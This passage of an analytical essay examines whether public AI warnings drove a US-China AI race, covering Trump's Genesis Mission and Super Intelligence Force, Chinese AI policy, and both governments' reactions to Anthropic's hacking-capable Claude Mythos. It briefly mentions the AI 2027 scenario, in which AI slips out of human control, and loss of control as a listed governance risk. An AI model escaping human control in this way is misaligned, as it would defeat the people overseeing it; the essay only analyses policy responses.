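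Companies have also cited the race with China to oppose rules that safety warnings inspired. In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including when it asked for looser copyright limits on training data.

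### Did officials read "Situational Awareness"?

National security writers read Aschenbrenner's essay. Within two months of its publication, Kannegieter (2024) criticised its assumptions in *AI Timelines and National Security* on Lawfare, a site that many people in the field follow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he had expected "some general or national security person" to read the essay and decide that it required action. His guess is plausible, but he was describing an imagined reader. Link 2 needs a memo, testimony or interview in which an official credits the essay with changing his or her mind, and none is known.

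There is better evidence for a different warning, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI slips out of human control during a race between the United States and China. Vice President JD Vance has said that he read it. When an interviewer asked him about a pause, he did not rule it out, but he worried that China would keep going. Some readers of that exchange think the warning failed, because it brought Vance straight back to the race. Others are encouraged that he would discuss a pause at all, and point out that Washington has treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade or more. If they are right about that, Vance would probably have raised China whatever he had read.

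### Dominance without AGI

Several of the officials who pushed hardest for American dominance in AI did not believe AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The first line of the administration's AI Action Plan nevertheless described the United States as being in a race for global dominance. An executive order issued the same month, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), sought "continued technological dominance" by getting other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards.

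These men show that a government can adopt a race policy while rejecting the warning that is supposed to cause it. They had other reasons for supporting it, some of them commercial. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks was an investor in several AI companies, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use, wanted to sell more of them abroad.

Belief in AGI does seem to change the kind of race a government runs. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the others, every advanced chip sold to China increases the danger, and Biden's officials restricted sales. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which makes sense if the winner is the country whose technology everyone uses. The warnings may therefore have made American policy more hostile to China without doing much to speed up American AI. But the Trump administration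 inherited a story about a race that earlier warnings had helped to spread, and its officials could reject the part about AGI and still benefit from the alarm.

Their influence did not last. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Sacks had moved to an outside advisory council and Krishnan was about to leave, although a colleague at the National Economic Council was continuing their work.

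### Genesis and "Super Intelligence"

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The program is much more modest than that language suggests. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Energy Department is to speed up research in many fields by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform where AI can help plan and run experiments. The comparison partly reflects the laboratories' history, since some of them began as Manhattan Project sites.

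The next order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" (White House, 2026), published on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026) and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. Until the definition changes, the new term arguably covers even an email spam filter. Because agencies have been told to use the term, its appearance in government documents will not show that officials have come to believe in superintelligence.

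Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the country in the lead. Its four leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and have 120 days to report. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The Force is to deal with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, which would be unusual for a secret weapons project.

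Set against the five features of the original Manhattan Project, neither program comes as close as the commission's proposal did:

| Criterion | The commission's proposal | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money | Multiyear federal contracts for AI companies | Federal laboratories and supercomputers, for science | Coordinates existing work |
| Central direction | Left to the executive branch | Energy Department, with 15 agencies taking part | Four officials coordinate policy but do not run the companies |
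| Secrecy | Not in the recommendation | Public | Public |
| One goal | AGI, loosely defined | Faster research in many fields | American leadership in AI generally |
| A presumed rival | China | Competitors for "global technology dominance" | Any country that might take the lead |

The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win. The stated reason is that whoever builds the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. This is still Sacks's definition of winning, though the technology is now called "Super Intelligence."

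The government has done more to speed up AI by easing rules on private companies. A July 2025 order shortened federal permitting for data centres, and the AI Action Plan called for fewer regulations and discouraged states from passing their own. These measures count towards link 3, because the administration justified them by the need to beat other countries. But Sacks and Krishnan were advising the administration at the time, and Krishnan was telling people that AGI was not coming soon.

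## How China and the United States responded to Claude Mythos

American officials have justified their AI policies by citing the need to beat China, but people disagree about whether China was racing towards AGI at all. The answer affects how to interpret Beijing's actions after April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software by itself.

### What China was aiming at

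China's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, which aims to put AI to use in every sector of the economy. According to *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), the government first outlined the initiative in 2024, and the Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan then made it part of national planning. The Recommendations treat AI as a "general-purpose technology", which means a technology with many uses, like electricity, and not artificial general intelligence (AGI).

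Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. In his account they and most of the industry were running several other races:

- Efficiency. Chinese developers had fewer chips and less capital than American ones, so they worked on getting more out of each chip. Some of their models switch on only a fraction of their parts for each piece of text, or store numbers less precisely to save memory. Some companies also trained models on the outputs of better American ones, though Chan thinks this explains only part of their progress.
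- Adoption. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and adapt them. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.
- Machines. The latest Five-Year Plan gives priority to robots and other physical uses of AI, as does a new $138 billion state venture fund.

The spending figures fit his account. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The Chinese state builds data centres, but The Wire China reported no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI.

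Chan does use the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" for China's effort to make its own computer chips. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but he thinks American measures against Huawei and the later export controls greatly sped up the effort. By 2025, Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market, where Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. The current Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

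So China's nearest equivalent to a crash program was a response to US government actions. Public warnings could have contributed only indirectly, by persuading Americans to impose the controls.

### The case that China was already racing

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, disputes this picture, arguing that the Communist Party treats AGI and the spread of practical AI as two parts of one strategy. He traces the AGI goal to the State Council's 2017 plan, which listed general AI among its research subjects. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a lever in global technological competition. In 2020 the Beijing city government and national ministries backed a new institute to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to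 seize the advantage in AI.

CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* goes further and says that DeepSeek's success confirmed a race to AGI, and that AGI is a goal of Chinese companies, institutes and the national government.

The institute and the city's measures are good evidence that public money supports AGI research. Johnson's reading of national policy is less well supported. He cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry told its units to plan for "general" large models as well as industry-specific ones, but "general" here most naturally means "not specialised". He also says that the State Council's AI+ document of August 2025 "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark. But the passages he quotes are about AI agents, foundation models and an "intelligent economy", and only his interpretation connects them to AGI. None of this amounts to the centrally directed program that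 the U.S.-China commission wanted for the United States.

Chan and Johnson disagree more about China's aims than about whether American warnings caused a race. If Chan is right, the Chinese state was not racing to AGI in April 2026, so the warnings had not caused such a race. Johnson thinks the goal was taking shape by 2017, and most of the steps he lists came before "Situational Awareness" appeared in 2024. He links the renewed confidence of 2025 to a Chinese success, DeepSeek's R1. American essays may have reinforced Chinese ambitions, but neither account treats them as a main cause.

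### A model that few people could use

Mythos is a closer test of the whole chain from warning to government response than any essay, because the warning came with a working system. Anthropic said publicly that the model could find software flaws on its own, and restricted access to it. Through Project Glasswing, it let more than 40 organisations use a preview version to strengthen their defences. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that China was left out.

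By May, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found weaknesses that experts had missed for decades, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

Mythos is a narrower test than the debate about AGI calls for, since a model that finds software flaws does not give its owner dominance over every rival. But it has a date, officials in both countries reacted to it, and some of them gave reasons. A reaction might have had any of three causes:

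- the publicity, meaning what Anthropic said about the model
- the capability, meaning what the model could do, however people learned of it
- the exclusion, meaning that American organisations had the model and Chinese ones did not.

If the publicity around Mythos caused Beijing's reaction, Anthropic could have said less. But saying less would not have helped if Beijing was reacting to its exclusion from access. Wider access might have calmed Beijing, though it would also have given more people a hacking tool.

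### Beijing's reaction

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, made the bluntest demand for a Chinese counterpart. On 24 June he told a conference in Beijing that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon" and that China needed its own. According to Shen, he said that the model had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and much cheaper, and he called Project Glasswing an "astute" American move. He complained that American organisations could scan Chinese systems for weaknesses while China was not even allowed to see the model. He argued that a domestic equivalent would give China "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", much as nuclear states deter one another.

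This is an argument for racing, based on both Mythos's capabilities and exclusion from access to them. Publicity also contributed to it, since Zhou had no access to Mythos. He probably couldn't have measured a hundredfold speed-up himself and presumably relied on what others had said. He also runs a company that sells cybersecurity and could profit from a national effort. American contractors had made similar appeals about China, and Zhou's speech is no better evidence of government policy than those appeals were.

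In July, there were reports of moves to restrict access to Chinese models. Such restrictions could be defensive, if they kept hacking tools away from criminals, or competitive, if they kept useful technology from Americans. They would also fit poorly with China's promotion of open models. The following month, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese officials privately feared the United States could turn a model they were unable to obtain into an offensive weapon. If the report is accurate, these officials held the belief that the second link in the chain requires, though this doesn't show that China has started a program in response.

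The clearest official statement came in September from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen cited what the models could do and did not allege that anyone had used either against China. He was concerned that such systems could find flaws in bulk, chain them into an attack and make complex hacking cheap, which would put critical infrastructure at risk.

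Chen's article is the best evidence that a senior Chinese official took notice of Mythos, but much of it is about other things. The first of the six risks he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the party's rule. He also complained about American export controls and closed models, and called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up. According to Martin's summary, the article does not call for a crash program.

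A day later the same regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which covers autonomous agents and robots and lists loss of control as a core risk. The framework is not legally binding, although China already requires public AI services to pass a security review before launch. It came out on the opening day of National Cybersecurity Week, which suggests a coordinated campaign for that event more than a reply to Anthropic. Still, a state that cared only about winning the AI race would have had little reason to rank loss of control so high among the risks.

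### Washington speeds up and tests

The American government reacted to the same abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and urged the financial sector to prepare, according to the Carnegie article. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced models could change cyber attack and defence within months.

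The White House also issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI in June. Both speed up AI adoption and add testing. Faster adoption counts as racing when its purpose is to stay ahead of China, while testing is a defensive measure that can delay a release. Critics of public warnings can therefore cite the adoption measures, and defenders can cite the testing. The directives came two months after Mythos, but this timing does not show whether Mythos prompted either kind of measure, because the administration had wanted faster adoption since 2025.

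On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the decision came during a scandal over alleged spying connected with Nvidia. The scandal may explain the decision better than Anthropic's statements seven months earlier.

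More generally, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Zhou had similarly argued that China needed a powerful model because the United States had one. This is a small-scale security dilemma, since each man cited what the other country's models could do as a reason to advance his own country's.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

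American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before Mythos, in Geneva in 2024, but achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar mismatch, with Beijing seeing the dialogue largely as a way to steady the relationship and Washington seeing it as a channel for managing risk.

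In 2026 both governments tried again:

- **May.** Trump visited Beijing, and China announced a new AI dialogue. Bessent said the two countries would soon discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.
- **September.** The first dialogue took place during trade talks in the United States, as the commerce ministry in Beijing confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue formal, hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.
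- **November.** Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th.

The September agreement left the details open. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They match closely, except that the White House version calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese version says "in" November. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, explained in October that time had been short. It listed what the negotiators still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to do so.

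Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi produced less than that. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, and that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.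 BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase isn't in Xinhua's account, and BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so its report is weak evidence of a diplomatic commitment.

Neither Bessent's remarks to reporters nor the Chinese account mentions a November session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri (2026) was still asking in the Chinese magazine Caixin what the two countries should discuss next. He proposed that they discuss the steps developers must take before releasing a system.

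The talks are a form of cooperation, though most of it has yet to be put into practice. Mythos probably helped bring them about. The Carnegie article began its case for new talks by describing what Mythos and GPT-5.5 had done, and argued that Chinese models would soon pose the same danger. Bessent first warned banks about AI attacks, then proposed a protocol with Beijing. But both governments also wanted calmer relations and a lasting trade truce, and might have put AI on the agenda without Mythos.

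| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Stated or likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Bessent's proposed protocol | Cooperation | Powerful models reaching non-state actors |
| June | US order and memorandum | Racing and defence | Adoption and testing; link to Mythos uncertain |
| 24 June | Zhou's call for a Chinese Mythos | Racing, but from a company | Capability and exclusion |
| September | Chen's article | Defence | Capability, among many other risks |
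| September | Chinese governance framework | Defence | Autonomous agents and loss of control |
| September | AI dialogue and incident channel | Cooperation | Shared AI risks |
| 16 November | Tighter US chip controls | Slowing a rival | Rivalry with China and the Nvidia scandal |
| 19 November | Human role in military decisions | Cooperation | Fear of autonomous military action |

### Would Beijing have been alarmed anyway?

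The publicity may not be to blame, since a model this good at hacking could have alarmed Beijing however quietly Anthropic had handled it. Chen named both Mythos and a competing company's model, and worried about what they could do. More than 40 organisations were using Mythos to look for flaws, and they could not have repaired widely used software without other people noticing. Martin points out that reports of software vulnerabilities reached record levels after June, although cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

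Chinese users had also seen firsthand that AI could help find security flaws. Shortly before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to hunt for vulnerabilities. The group, which included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, found several flaws in a major security product that were unknown to its maker. The Chinese government did not need a press release about Mythos to understand where the technology was heading, because students in China could already do this with Claude.

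Silence might even have made matters worse. Chinese intelligence might have discovered a secret hacking model held by American companies, much as Flyorov discovered the bomb project, and officials in Beijing would then have had good reason to think it was a weapon. Anthropic's announcement at least stated a defensive purpose that outsiders could examine, even if Zhou did not find it reassuring.

Despite this objection, the publicity still bears some responsibility. Beijing could not test Mythos, so it had to base its first impression on what Anthropic and its partners chose to reveal. Within three months, the announcement had given Zhou a specific model to name and a grievance to raise, whereas scattered evidence from software repairs might have taken longer to cause concern. The announcement probably caused alarm sooner and gave it a target. Showing that it also started a state race would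 require a Chinese budget or order for a domestic Mythos that officials justified by citing Anthropic's claims, and neither Zhou's speech nor Chen's article provides that evidence.
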